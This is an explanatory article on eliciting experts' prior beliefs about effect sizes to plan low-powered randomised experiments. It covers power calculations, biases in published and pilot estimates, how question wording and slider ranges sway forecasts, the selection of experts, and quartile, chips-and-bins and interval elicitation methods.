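# Using experts' prior beliefs about effect sizes to plan low-powered experiments

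## Effect sizes, power and the small study

Researchers planning a randomised experiment must choose how many people to enrol, and the right number depends on the size of the treatment's effect, which they don't yet know. They therefore assume an effect, often a single figure from an earlier paper. They can also ask experts how large the effect is likely to be, turn the answers into a probability distribution, and use it to judge what a study of a given size could show. Statisticians call the structured questioning *elicitation*. They call the distribution a *prior* because it expresses belief about an unknown quantity before the study's data come in.

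The assumption matters most when the study is small, and a little arithmetic shows why.

### The arithmetic of a two-arm comparison

In a randomised comparison, chance assigns people to treatment or control, so the two groups ("arms") differ at the outset only by luck. The effect size is the average difference in outcome that the treatment causes. Researchers state it in raw units, such as points on a test, or in standard deviations of the outcome, the usual measure of how widely individuals vary around their average.

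Take a team that wants to compare a new training course with the usual one. It can afford 120 people, 60 in each arm, and it scores them on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, so an effect of 0.3 means three tenths of a standard deviation. The team will estimate the effect by subtracting the control group's average score from the treated group's. Another 120 people, or another shuffle of the same 120, would give a somewhat different answer. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect that comes from this kind of chance. For arms of n people and an outcome with standard deviation σ, it is

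SE = σ × √(2/n)

which here gives √(2/60) = 0.183. The square root is what makes precision expensive: to halve the standard error, the team would have to enrol four times as many people.

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the team could repeat the study many times, 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. With 60 per arm, the interval extends 0.36 to either side, so an estimate of 0.3 has an interval from −0.06 to 0.66. By convention, a result is statistically significant at the two-sided 5% level when the interval excludes zero. A course with no effect would still produce a significant result in 5% of studies.

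Power is the probability of a significant result if the true effect has one stated value. Suppose that value is 0.3. Estimates from repeated studies would then scatter around 0.3, and only those beyond 0.358 would count as significant. That cut-off lies 0.32 standard errors above the true effect, and about 38% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. In general, writing δ for the true effect and Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve to the left of x,

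power = Φ(δ/SE − 1.96) + Φ(−δ/SE − 1.96)

where the last term is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, usually tiny. So if the course really does add 0.3, the team will fail to show it about five times in eight.

Researchers usually plan experiments to have 80% or 90% power. For 80% power, the true effect δ must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, which requires n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)² people per arm, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome.

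| True effect (standard deviations) | Power with 60 per arm | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1,570 |
| 0.2 | 19% | 393 |
| 0.3 | 38% | 175 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 63 |
| 0.8 | 99% | 25 |

The same 120 people make a perfectly respectable study or a nearly hopeless one, depending on a number the team has to guess.

### Why anyone runs a study this small

A low-powered study has power well below the 80% that researchers customarily aim for, at plausible effect sizes. Such studies are the norm in medicine. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected 23,747 trial results from the Cochrane database, a large library of medical reviews, and estimated that the median trial had 13% power at its true effect. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) estimates that between 10.1%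 and 11.4% of Cochrane trials have at least 80% power. Some trials have low power because their treatments do almost nothing, and no affordable trial of such a treatment would have much power.

Often there are too few patients. European rules count a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000, and *Experimental designs for small randomised clinical trials* cites estimates of 6,000 to 8,000 such diseases. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* describes an extreme case, a trial in a very rare autoimmune disease of children that planned to randomise eight patients, four to each arm, and compare how many in each arm had a flare. With the test the investigators chose, a result in the drug's favour could reach two-sided significance at 5% only if all four children on placebo had a flare and none of the four on the drug did.

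In other studies, money limits the sample size, for instance when the participants are skilled professionals whom the researchers must pay for weeks of work. Sometimes a decision can't wait for a larger sample, as in an epidemic. And some questions are about things of which there are few, such as countries. The forum essay *Reality is often underpowered* points out that even if every country agreed to let chance decide whether it adopted a policy, the sample would be about 200.

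There is a serious case against running underpowered studies at all. The biostatistician Frank Harrell, quoted by Tanboga (2026) in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, thinks underpowered trials are worse than none, because they mislead readers who don't consider power. His harshest summary of one is "The money was spent." Parmar, Sydes and Morris (2016), in *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?*, argue from the patients' point of view. If three trials of effective treatments each have only 50% power, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 87.5%. That may be good enough in a common disease. In a rare disease, there may be only one trial in five or ten years, so the chance of detecting an effective treatment in that time is just that trial's power. They therefore recommend that investigators recruit in more countries, widen the eligibility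 rules and follow patients for longer before accepting lower power.

That seems right, and a team should try all of it first. But some teams will still end up with 60 per arm. Whether they should then go ahead depends on which row of the table applies to them, and they can't work that out from the general objection to small studies.

### Where the assumed effect usually comes from

The standard British advice is *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018), which UK medical research funders commissioned. The target difference is the effect that a trial is designed to detect reliably. The guidance allows designers to choose a difference because it is important to somebody (patients, clinicians or those who pay) or because it is realistic. Some statisticians think it should always be both.

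Trial protocols often give no basis for their target effect size. Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025), in *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, reviewed 50 trials that a Dutch ethics committee had approved and found no stated basis in 23 of them. The target exceeded the observed effect in 40 of the 50 trials. The median target was 0.60 standard deviations, and the median observed effect was 0.43. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, a trial planned for an effect of 0.60 needs almost twice as many people as planned if the true effect is 0.43.

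**Published estimates.** Most teams that do explain their target base it on the literature, where significant results are more likely to appear. Suppose the training course truly adds 0.3. A study with 60 per arm reaches significance in the right direction only if its estimate exceeds 0.36, so every significant result in that direction is an overestimate. Teams still do this, although Lane and Dunlap made the point in 1978, in a passage that *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) quotes.

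Planning on published effect sizes can leave a study badly underpowered. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers, mostly with samples large enough to make detecting the original effect nearly certain. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. For two equal groups, those correlations correspond to differences of roughly 0.52 and 0.20 standard deviations. A team that planned on 0.52 would calculate that it needed 59 people per arm for 80% power. If the true difference were 0.20, it would have only 19% power. Tyner and colleagues expected some shrinkage because they chose only positive claims, and a planner who draws on published successes selects in much the same way.

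Averaging many published studies doesn't remove the bias, because the studies being averaged were themselves selected. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, note that statisticians can pull such estimates towards zero, but only with further assumptions about how effects are distributed. They say a team with plenty of past data from the same design and population should just use those data, but few teams have them.

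**Pilot studies.** Running a small pilot avoids publication bias, but the estimate is far too noisy to use for planning the main trial. Gelman and colleagues imagine a pilot of 200 people with a disease, in which 94% of the 100 treated patients survive, against 90% of the 100 controls. The estimated effect is 0.04 and its standard error is also 0.04, so the data are consistent with anything from a 4-point harm to a 12-point benefit. Suppose the team takes 0.04 at face value and sizes the main trial for 80% power, but the treatment really raises survival from 92% to 93%. The true effect is a quarter of the pilot's estimate, so the trial needs 4² = 16 times as many people as the team calculated. At the planned size, the true effect is about 0.7 standard errors from zero and the power is roughly 11%.

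Selection also affects pilot estimates. A team tends to go on to the main study when the pilot result implies that an affordable sample will be enough, and to drop the idea otherwise. *Minimising sample size across analysis strategies in preclinical research* (2026) describes this as follow-up bias. It inflates the effect estimates that reach the planning stage, even if every pilot is unbiased.

Cook and colleagues therefore advise against using a pilot to choose a realistic difference, though they recommend pilots for other inputs, such as the outcome's standard deviation or the control group's success rate. The Dutch protocols offer slight evidence the other way, since trials that relied on pilot data for the effect or the standard deviation overshot little or not at all. But only three of the 50 had taken the target from a pilot alone, too few to rely on.

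The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations as small, medium and large effects, and many researchers pick one of these labels when they have no other basis for an effect size. The label contains no information about the treatment, but it determines the sample size. A team that can afford 60 participants per arm may choose "medium" because it requires only 63. Gelman and colleagues think these labels can be wildly optimistic in fields where most improvements are now incremental.

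Standardised effects also depend on who takes part. A course that adds 3 points to a test has an effect of 0.3 in a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, but the same 3-point gain is an effect of 0.5 in a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 6. Cook and colleagues say that a target should be based on a standardised effect alone only as a last resort.

**The smallest difference worth detecting.** This is the best-justified effect size to plan around. The team asks how small a benefit would still justify using the treatment, and makes the trial big enough to detect it. In Tanboga's example of a trial on cardiovascular deaths, a 5% relative reduction in the death rate would generally not change practice, but a 20% reduction would. After the trial, readers can use the same threshold to check whether the confidence interval rules out a worthwhile benefit.

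The smallest worthwhile difference is a value judgement, and it doesn't establish how likely the course is to produce a benefit that large. The team also needs to estimate the course's likely effect. Suppose the training team decides that a gain under 0.2 isn't worth the course fees. With 60 people per arm, the study has 19% power to detect a gain of 0.2. If the course probably adds 0.5, the study still has a good chance of detecting the effect. If the course probably adds 0.02, a study with 393 people per arm would waste more resources than one with 60.

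When a power calculation calls for more participants than a team can recruit, the team may be tempted to start from the sample it can get and choose the target effect to fit. Sixty participants per arm give 80% power to detect an effect of 0.51, so the team writes 0.51 into the protocol. Parmar and colleagues call an unrealistically large target low power "in disguise". Their example is EURAMOS-1, a trial in osteosarcoma, a bone cancer with 150 to 200 new cases a year in the UK. Its designers planned for 576 patients, assuming the new treatment would cut the rate of relapse, death and similar events by 37%. Parmar and colleagues thought 30% more realistic, which would require 929 patients with the same design.

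### From one number to a distribution

Asking an expert for a single best guess doesn't avoid these problems. Gelman and colleagues describe a doctor who wanted to try an existing drug on high-risk coronavirus patients. He planned for 126 patients, enough for 80% power if the drug raised survival by 25 percentage points, an estimate he called conservative. He accepted that the drug might not work, but saw no reason to enlarge the trial to detect a 10-point gain, because he was sure that if the drug worked at all, its effect would be large. If the true gain had been 10 points, his trial would have had about 20% power, and 80% power would have required nearly 800 patients.

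The doctor left his uncertainty about the effect size out of the calculation. A prior includes it by assigning probabilities to possible effects, such as one near zero, one of 5 or 10 points, or one of 25 or more. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes a design prior, used to work out how a study is likely to perform, from an analysis prior, which researchers combine with the data afterwards. A team can plan with a design prior and still analyse its results in the conventional way.

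Experts can still be wrong, because they have read the same inflated effect sizes as everyone else and have their own hopes for the results. For this reason, Gelman and colleagues would rather ask them how the effect varies from person to person than ask directly for the average. In the Dutch sample, trials that sought expert opinion were among those that overestimated the effect most, though only two protocols had based the target effect size on expert opinion alone.

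The training team first writes down exactly which effect it is asking about and chooses three experts. It asks each expert for a few numbers, fits a distribution to each set of answers, and combines the three distributions into one prior. It averages the study's power over this prior to get the assurance, then works out how wide the confidence interval will be and how far a significant estimate is likely to overshoot the true effect. Finally, it checks the prior against the record of similar forecasts, corrects it where that record is poor, and decides whether to enrol the 120 people.

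## Choosing the question and the experts

Before anyone estimates the effect, the training team has to define it in writing. Drug regulators call such a definition an *estimand*, and FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) tells companies to settle it before they choose a method of analysis. For the course, the effect might be the difference in average test score, six months after enrolment, between everyone assigned to the new course and everyone assigned to the usual one, whether or not they attend. The team would express this difference in standard deviations of the participants' scores.

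That is a clumsy sentence, but an expert who never sees it will fill in the details from her own experience.

| Detail to fix | In the training study | What an expert may picture instead |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Everyone who enrols | The students who gain most |
| Treatment as delivered | Ordinary instructors teach the course | The course's designer teaches it |
| Comparison | The usual course | No course |
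| Outcome | Score on the whole test | Score on the topics the new course stresses |
| Time | Six months after enrolment | The last day of the course |
| Units | Standard deviations among all participants | Standard deviations within a more uniform class |
| People who don't attend | Count in the arm chance gave them | Drop out of the comparison |

Each substitution in the last column tends to make the course look better, so these errors won't cancel out.

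An *intention to treat* analysis keeps people in the arm they started in, whatever they do afterwards, so it estimates the average effect over everyone assigned to treatment. Suppose an expert correctly predicts that people who attend will gain 0.4, but a quarter of those assigned never attend and gain nothing. The average effect is then 0.3, which gives the study 38% power instead of the 59% it would have with an effect of 0.4. The team can ask experts separately about attendance and the gain among attenders, then multiply the answers. *Assessing the Impact of Intercurrent Events on Power and Sample Size* (2026) proposes something similar for drug trials, with priors on how often events such as stopping treatment occur and on patients' outcomes afterwards.

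The choice of population can matter even more. Gelman and colleagues imagine a life-saving treatment in a carefully screened trial, where 30% of the patients would survive without it, 5% would die even with it, and the treatment saves the other 65%, an effect of 65 percentage points. In a broader trial, 60% might survive anyway and 20% die anyway, so the same drug, working in the same way, would have an effect of 20 points. An expert who knows the drug from the first kind of trial could be badly wrong about its effect in the second, even if everything they believe about how the drug works is true.

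Dallow, Best and Montague (2017), in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation*, describe a case from the drug company GSK, which had used elicitation for over 30 studies in two years. While a group was reviewing the evidence for a planned trial in children, an expert from outside the project pointed out that the drug was unlikely to help the children the team meant to enrol. The experts gave their numbers only after the group had agreed that the trial needed patients whose disease was less well controlled.

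Sometimes the question asks experts about a different effect from the one the experiment will estimate. Noor, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies*, asked 11 gastroenterologists about treatments for fistulas in Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. They told the experts to estimate each drug's maximal efficacy, assuming that the rest of the patient's care was as good as possible. A trial in ordinary hospitals would estimate efficacy under ordinary care, which is probably lower. The experts also had to discuss which control treatment each of them had pictured.

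### The true effect and the study's estimate

Even with the definition settled, "What do you think the study will find?" is a different question from "What do you think the effect is?" The study's estimate is the true effect plus an error due to chance. Since the error is unrelated to the size of the true effect, the variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

forecast variance = prior variance + SE²

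The forecast variance describes the expert's uncertainty about the estimate, and the prior variance her uncertainty about the true effect. If she has forecast the estimate, the team gets back to the prior by subtraction:

prior variance = forecast variance − SE²

With 60 people per arm, SE² is 2/60, or 0.033. Suppose one expert forecasts an estimate of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Her prior variance for the true effect is 0.0625 − 0.033 = 0.029, so her prior standard deviation is 0.17. If the team used 0.25 instead, it would count sampling error twice, because the power calculation already allows for it.

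Another expert forecasts the estimate with a standard deviation of 0.15. The subtraction then gives 0.0225 − 0.033, which is negative and so can't be a variance. Even someone who knew the true effect exactly would forecast the estimate with a standard deviation of 0.18, so this expert is claiming to predict the estimate better than that person could. Most likely he was thinking of the true effect, in which case 0.15 is a sensible prior standard deviation and the team shouldn't subtract anything, but the team has to ask him which he meant.

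Guessing which quantity an expert meant is risky because the team can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If an expert gives a standard deviation of 0.20 for the true effect and the team treats it as a forecast of the study's result, subtracting the sampling variance leaves a standard deviation of 0.08, which makes a fairly uncertain expert look very confident. The mistake wouldn't matter much in a study with 6,000 people per arm, where the standard error would be 0.018, but in a low-powered study the standard error is about as large as the experts' own uncertainty.

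Dallow and colleagues found that experts often struggle with the idea of a true effect and include sampling error in their answers. To address this, they describe the true effect as the result of an infinitely large trial. They also found that when data were scarce, experts tended to give the effect they wanted to see, so whoever runs the session has to watch for wishful answers and ask for reasons.

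An expert may also answer about individuals when asked about the average. If she pictures how differently two students might fare, she will give a far wider range than her belief about the average justifies. In *A framework for extending trial design to facilitate missing data sensitivity analyses*, Mason, Grieve and colleagues (2020) call it crucial that experts answer about the average for a group of similar patients. They were asking about patients who hadn't returned questionnaires, but the problem is the same.

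### Questions that experts can answer

When an outcome is yes or no, statisticians often express the effect as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it, and the odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's. Many models use the logarithm of this ratio, but hardly any doctors think in these terms. If 5 of 20 control patients and 10 of 20 treated patients recover, the odds are 1/3 and 1, so the odds ratio is 3 and its logarithm is 1.10. If 15 of 20 control patients recover instead, the same odds ratio means that 18 of 20 treated patients do. A log odds ratio of 1.10 can therefore mean five extra recoveries in 20 patients or only three, depending on how many patients recover without the treatment.

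Even specialists can mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. Noor and colleagues report a group prior for the drug upadacitinib centred on a log odds ratio of 1.10, which they explain as remission being about three times more likely than on placebo. Their own average remission rates are 44% for the drug and 22% for placebo, which makes remission twice as likely.

It's better to ask experts about things they have seen and let the statistician convert their answers into an effect size. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)*, suggest asking doctors how many of 20 patients like those in the trial would have the outcome under standard care, and then how many would have it under the new treatment. The two answers won't be independent, because people tend to use the first as an anchor for the second.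 Suppose an expert's standard deviation is 10 percentage points for each arm. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard deviation of 14 points for the difference, but with a correlation of 0.8 it is only 6. One way to handle this dependence is to name a control rate and ask what the treated rate would be if that control rate were true. The study plan must still allow for uncertainty in the control rate.

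Test scores also need explaining. Mason and colleagues labelled a 51-point symptom scale from "mild" to "severe" so that nurses and doctors could tell what a score of 18 meant. For the training course, the team could explain that an effect of 0.3 means the average person on the new course would outscore 62% of those on the usual one.

Jiang and colleagues advise asking experts only about the control arm if they have never used the new treatment, and giving the treatment effect a deliberately vague prior. This is reasonable for analysing data, where a vague prior lets the data dominate, but it doesn't work for planning. A very wide prior puts most of its probability on enormous effects, so almost any study would seem certain to find an effect. A team planning a trial of a new course needs somebody's judgement about the effect, even if it comes from experience with similar courses.

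### What a slider can do to a forecast

The layout of a question can also change the answer. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) measured this effect in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*. They collected 772 predictions from 106 people, mostly academics, doctoral students and researchers, about the results of three large field experiments then under way in Africa: home visits to encourage HIV testing in Mozambique, teacher training in Rwanda, and cash and other transfers to poor households in Burkina Faso. Each person saw a randomly chosen version of the form.

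| Feature | Versions | Average forecast (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect used in a worked example | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.16 or 0.17 |
| Units | Raw units or standard deviations | 0.16 or 0.17 |
| Way of answering | Typed number or slider | 0.16 or 0.17 |
| Ends of the slider | ±0.5 or ±1.0 | 0.12 or 0.21 |

Only the ends of the slider made a clear difference to the forecasts, and that difference was large. The whole distribution shifted with the narrow slider, and only one person who used it chose the maximum of 0.5, so it wasn't simply cutting off high answers. People may have taken the range as a hint about which effects were reasonable, or they may have anchored on it.

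With 60 people per arm, a study has 10% power if the effect is 0.12 and 21% if it is 0.21. Reaching 80% power would take about 1,090 people per arm for the smaller effect and 356 for the larger, so the choice of slider can triple the sample size. The experiment can't show which slider gave better forecasts, because nobody yet knew the results. It also collected single numbers rather than distributions. Still, it gives a good reason to let experts set their own range first.

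O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends this, and he has seen the same kind of anchoring in his own courses. He asked about 180 participants for the probability that there were more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that there were more than 2 million. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. The participants weren't a random sample, but the order of the questions was random, and the pattern held with one exception across ten courses.

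### Building the average from individuals

Gelman and colleagues think that experts overestimate average effects partly because they picture the treatment working. Their method starts from that picture and then adjusts it:

1. Name a realistic effect for a case in which the treatment works as intended, and call it X. It can come from the literature, corrected for publication bias, and from knowledge of the subject.
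2. Consider the range of effects on individuals under real conditions, such as 0 to X.
3. Turn the range into a distribution. A bell curve centred on X/2, with a standard deviation of X/2, allows some people to gain more than X and some to lose.
4. Estimate the share of people for whom the treatment does nothing at all, because they don't take the pill or don't pay attention in class. The suggested default is 50% for direct treatments in medicine and social science, and 90% in marketing, where most people ignore what they see.

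The average effect is then

average effect ≈ (1 − share with no effect) × X/2

which comes to X/4 with the 50% default and X/20 with the 90% default. If an instructor says that the training course adds 0.8 when it works, the first guess at the average is 0.2, and the power of the 120-person study falls from 99% to 19%.

These figures depend heavily on the default share. If the course did nothing for only 20% of people, the average would be 0.32 and the power about 42%. Dividing a published effect by 4 also risks correcting twice, because a published effect is usually already an average over everyone in the study, including those the treatment didn't help. X/4 is hard to justify in that case, though it makes sense when X comes from an instructor's picture of a successful student.

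The spread in step 3 describes how people differ from one another, so it isn't the standard deviation of the prior. To get a prior, the team has to ask the expert how unsure they are about the inputs. If X could be between 0.4 and 1.0, and the share with no effect between 30% and 70%, the average effect could be between 0.06 and 0.35.

The evidence that the method helps is thin. Gelman and colleagues interviewed three researchers from Northwestern University's medical and engineering schools, whom they found through personal contacts. They asked each one for the average effect in a planned study if the treatment worked as intended. Then they asked about the people likely to benefit most and least, and how many participants would fall in between, and calculated the average these answers implied. All three researchers liked the exercise. One researcher's estimate didn't change. Another's answers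 implied an effect he found implausible, and he thought he might have put too many people in the group with the largest benefit.

The researchers found it hard to describe the people in the middle, so the published method asks only for a range and the share with no effect. The interviews therefore tested a harder version than the one Gelman and colleagues recommend, and nobody compared the answers with a study's results. The other support for the method is a calculation Gelman and a colleague made after a survey of 1,700 people. They had found that getting to know someone in a social group, such as the recently unemployed, shifted related political attitudes by only about 0.05 to 0.1 on a five-point scale, which was less than they had expected. To estimate the effect from individuals, they assumed that a third of people were open to change and that most of those would not move or would move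 only one point, which gives 0.1. But they chose those inputs when they already knew the survey result, and they admit that several were arbitrary.

The method is still worth using as a prompt, because it takes a few minutes and makes an expert think about the people the course won't help. The divisor of 4 is much less trustworthy.

### The dossier and the practice question

People give too much weight to whatever evidence comes easily to mind, especially recent studies and their own. The usual remedy is an evidence dossier, a summary of the relevant research that every expert reads before answering. O'Hagan advises circulating a draft so that the experts can add studies the team has missed. There may be little evidence to include. For a planned trial in a rare childhood bone disease, Ramanan and colleagues (2019) could offer only two reviews of old patient records, covering 11 children on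 one of the trial drugs and 11 on drugs from the same class as the other (*Defining consensus opinion to develop randomised controlled trials in rare diseases*).

Because published effects tend to be inflated, the team should also look for null and unpublished results, and show the experts how similar treatments have performed. Dallow and colleagues show their experts how often drugs at the same stage of development succeed. For an aid programme, a comparable figure would be the average effect of 0.12 standard deviations across 635 results, which DellaVigna and colleagues cite. The team should leave out its own hopes for the result. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* mentions a dossier that included projections of the survival data the experts were to judge, and the dossier's compilers conceded that this could have biased the answers.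 For the same reason, the training team shouldn't tell its experts that 60 people per arm would be enough to detect an effect of 0.51.

Experts also need practice, ideally on a question unrelated to the study. Jiang and colleagues suggest having them estimate tomorrow's noon temperature. In *Elicitation of expert prior opinion to design the BARJDM trial*, which prepared for a trial in a rare muscle disease, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2024) had doctors guess the proportion of black blocks in a jar of 60 pink and black ones. Training can take longer than the elicitation. The two-day meeting in *Bayesian trial of adalimumab versus secukinumab for children with juvenile idiopathic arthritis* had 105 minutes scheduled for an introduction to Bayesian methods and 60 for the formal questions.

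Written instructions alone are unreliable. O'Hagan recalls that the European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at one remote method failed because the experts had either not read or not understood the emailed instructions. Noor and colleagues sent their experts a training video, but some still changed their answers at the workshop because they had misread questions. Jiang and colleagues would have two outside specialists check the wording first, which seems the easiest safeguard.

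### Whom to ask

O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts for a group discussion, and Jiang and colleagues recommend 10 to 20. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest 15 to 30, because they want a precise average of single-number forecasts. Their forecasts for HIV testing had a standard deviation of 0.18 across forecasters. With that spread, the average of 20 forecasts would typically differ from the average of a very large group by about 0.04, and the average of three by about 0.10. The training team has only three experts, so its choice of experts could move the prior as much as the choice of slider did.

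The people who know a treatment best often have a stake in it, and in a small field there may be nobody else to ask. *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance* (2025) describes an elicitation for SPEEDY, a trial involving ambulance stations, in which the only two experts were the trial's co-leads. The exercise was otherwise careful, with a dossier and questions about observable quantities. In *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials*, nearly all the experts on a children's HIV trial were enrolling patients in that trial or others like it, though the researchers interviewed them before the relevant results were known.

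GSK tries to include some experts from outside the project, along with a statistician who knows the data. O'Hagan's protocol, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, has a form for recording conflicts of interest, which lets readers give the answers less weight but doesn't correct them. For the training study, a better arrangement would be for the course's designer to help with the dossier and answer factual questions, while three people who gain nothing if the study goes ahead provide the estimates.

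Experts who agree to take part may hold stronger views than those who decline, so Jiang and colleagues advise recording why people refuse. Ramanan and colleagues went further and picked their experts at random. Experts have to know the subject, but long experience and many publications are weak signs of good judgement.

Some answers will be unusable whichever experts a team chooses. Mason and colleagues excluded nine of their 68 completed questionnaires because the respondents had clearly misunderstood the task, judging by unmoved sliders and written comments. They had agreed the principles for exclusion beforehand but settled the detailed criteria only after looking at the answers, although they advise against this. A team that sets its criteria this late could persuade itself that its one pessimist misunderstood the question and should be excluded. It should write the criteria down before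 seeing any answers, and Jiang and colleagues note that the FDA recommends registering the whole elicitation plan before the first session.

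## Turning one expert's judgements into a distribution

Expert A can't write down the probability of every possible effect of the training course, so the interviewer asks her for a few numbers, fits a smooth curve to them and shows her what the curve implies. The main methods differ in which numbers the interviewer asks for.

### Quartiles and tertiles

O'Hagan starts by having the expert name a lower and an upper limit, chosen so that a true effect outside them would greatly surprise her. The interviewer then asks her to imagine hearing that somebody has measured the true effect and found it just outside these limits. The limits are wide enough if she would assume the measurement was wrong, but she should widen them if she would believe it.

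Next she gives her median, the value that the true effect is equally likely to fall above or below. She then divides each half into two equally likely parts, which gives the lower and upper quartiles. Some people call this method bisection because of the repeated halving. If she would rather bet on one of the four ranges than another, she should move a boundary. In the tertile version, she gives the median and then divides the whole range into three equally likely parts.

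The interviewer records that Expert A puts 25% of her probability below 0.25, 50% below 0.40 and 75% below 0.55, in standard deviations of the test score. The interviewer asks for her outer limits mostly to make her think about extremes, and they enter the fit only if the chosen curve needs end points.

Asking for the limits before the median is meant to reduce anchoring. People who start from a best guess tend to move too little from it, so their ranges are too narrow. If expert A has just given limits of −0.2 and 1.0, those numbers pull her median in opposite directions, and O'Hagan expects the pulls to roughly cancel. The argument is sensible, though he doesn't report a test of it.

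The bigger problem is that quartiles are unfamiliar. Half of the probability should lie outside them, and an expert who forgets this may give something closer to her full range. Confusing the two versions of the method also causes a large error. If the interviewer entered A's quartiles of 0.25 and 0.55 as tertiles, a bell curve fitted to them would have a standard deviation of 0.35 instead of 0.22.

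### Chips and bins

In the roulette method, also called the histogram or "chips and bins" method, the expert sees a row of about ten bins, each covering a range of possible effects. She stacks chips in the bins to show how likely she thinks each range is. If she puts three chips in one bin and one in the next, she thinks the first range is three times as likely. With 20 chips, each chip represents a probability of 5%. The interviewer adds up the chips from left to right to get the cumulative probability at the edge of each bin.

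Doctors can turn their judgements into a distribution with little training. *Bayesian treatment comparison using parametric mixture priors computed from elicited histograms* describes 17 physicians who built histograms by hand before a 70-patient trial in a childhood kidney disease.

However, the choice of bins can influence the answers, because people tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they see. O'Hagan tested this by asking participants in one of his courses for probabilities for how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Some saw a single bottom category, "less than 60", and gave it 7.7% on average. Others saw the same range split in two and gave the two parts a total of 10.4% on average. The sample was small, and he treats the result only as supportive evidence.

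A few misplaced chips can noticeably change the fitted curve. Suppose expert A had six bins, each 0.2 wide, running from −0.2 to 1.0. To match her beliefs, she would place about 1, 3, 6, 6, 3 and 1 chips in them, and a bell curve fitted to those chips would have a standard deviation of 0.24. If she moved one chip from each of the two middle bins to the bins at the ends, the standard deviation would rise to 0.30.

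O'Hagan also worries that experts arrange the chips to make a nice shape when they should be thinking about probabilities. He recommends asking for quartiles or tertiles instead.

The range of the bins also needs care. MATCH, a free web tool hosted by the University of Nottingham, lets experts answer by roulette, quartiles or tertiles. Its instructions advise making the range as small as possible, as long as the expert is certain it contains the true value. For a treatment effect, a slightly too wide range seems safer, because an expert can leave a bin empty but can't put a chip outside the grid.

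### Asking for an interval

The quickest method is to ask for a range that the expert is 95% sure contains the true effect. But people don't seem to distinguish between "95% sure" and "almost sure". O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow airport, a trip that takes 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others first gave a time they were almost sure of beating. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. This was another small sample, but it suggests that an expert's 95% range may not reflect 95% confidence.

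The prior implied by an expert's range depends on the probability level attached to that range. Suppose an expert gives a range from −0.05 to 0.85. A normal distribution fitted to this range has a standard deviation of 0.35 if the range is an 80% interval, 0.23 if it is a 95% interval, and 0.17 if it is a 99% interval.

In *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021), Bojke, Soares and colleagues advise against asking for an interval in a single step, because people then concentrate on a few possibilities that come easily to mind. They would ask for the lower bound, the upper bound and the median separately. Another version is to ask for a low value, a high value and a best guess, and then ask how confident the expert is that the range contains the truth, so that she sets the confidence level herself.

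A more radical solution, described in *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, is to ask people to make a series of comparisons instead of estimating values directly. In four experiments comparing it with eight direct methods, this approach greatly reduced overconfidence in people's ranges and gave more accurate best guesses.

### Comparing the methods

It is hard to tell which method captures beliefs best, because we can't directly observe what an expert believes. Bojke and colleagues therefore controlled what their participants knew. These were 72 students with a health background, who treated simulated patients with one of two pills and saw how many recovered. Each student then gave a distribution for a pill's success rate, using quartiles in some rounds and chips in others. Because the researchers knew which results each student had seen, they could calculate what the distribution should have been.

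On average, both methods centred the distributions about correctly. After seeing many consistent results, students gave distributions that were too wide, especially with quartiles. After seeing a few erratic results, they gave distributions that were too narrow, by about the same amount with either method. Planning a small study of a little-tested treatment is more like the second situation, so the experiment gives the training team little reason to prefer one method for its accuracy. The students preferred chips, by 47 to 23.

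Some evidence supports drawing the whole distribution. *Lay understanding of probability distributions* reports that laypeople did better when they drew a distribution on a screen, from which the researchers calculated averages and intervals, than when they were asked for those quantities directly.

Clinicians may feel differently from students. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* (Grigore, Peters and colleagues, 2016) had seven prostate cancer specialists use both a histogram and a hybrid method in interviews. In the hybrid method, the expert gives the lowest, highest and most likely values, a computer divides the range into four intervals, and the expert assigns a probability to each. The specialists found the histogram easier, and one never finished it. Five of the seven would choose the hybrid next time, and one reported thinking more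 when using it. The choice of method didn't change the conclusion of the cost-effectiveness model that used their answers.

With only three experts, the training team has time to ask each one for quartiles and then have them place chips as a check. If an expert's two answers don't match, that is a good reason to keep talking.

### Fitting the curve

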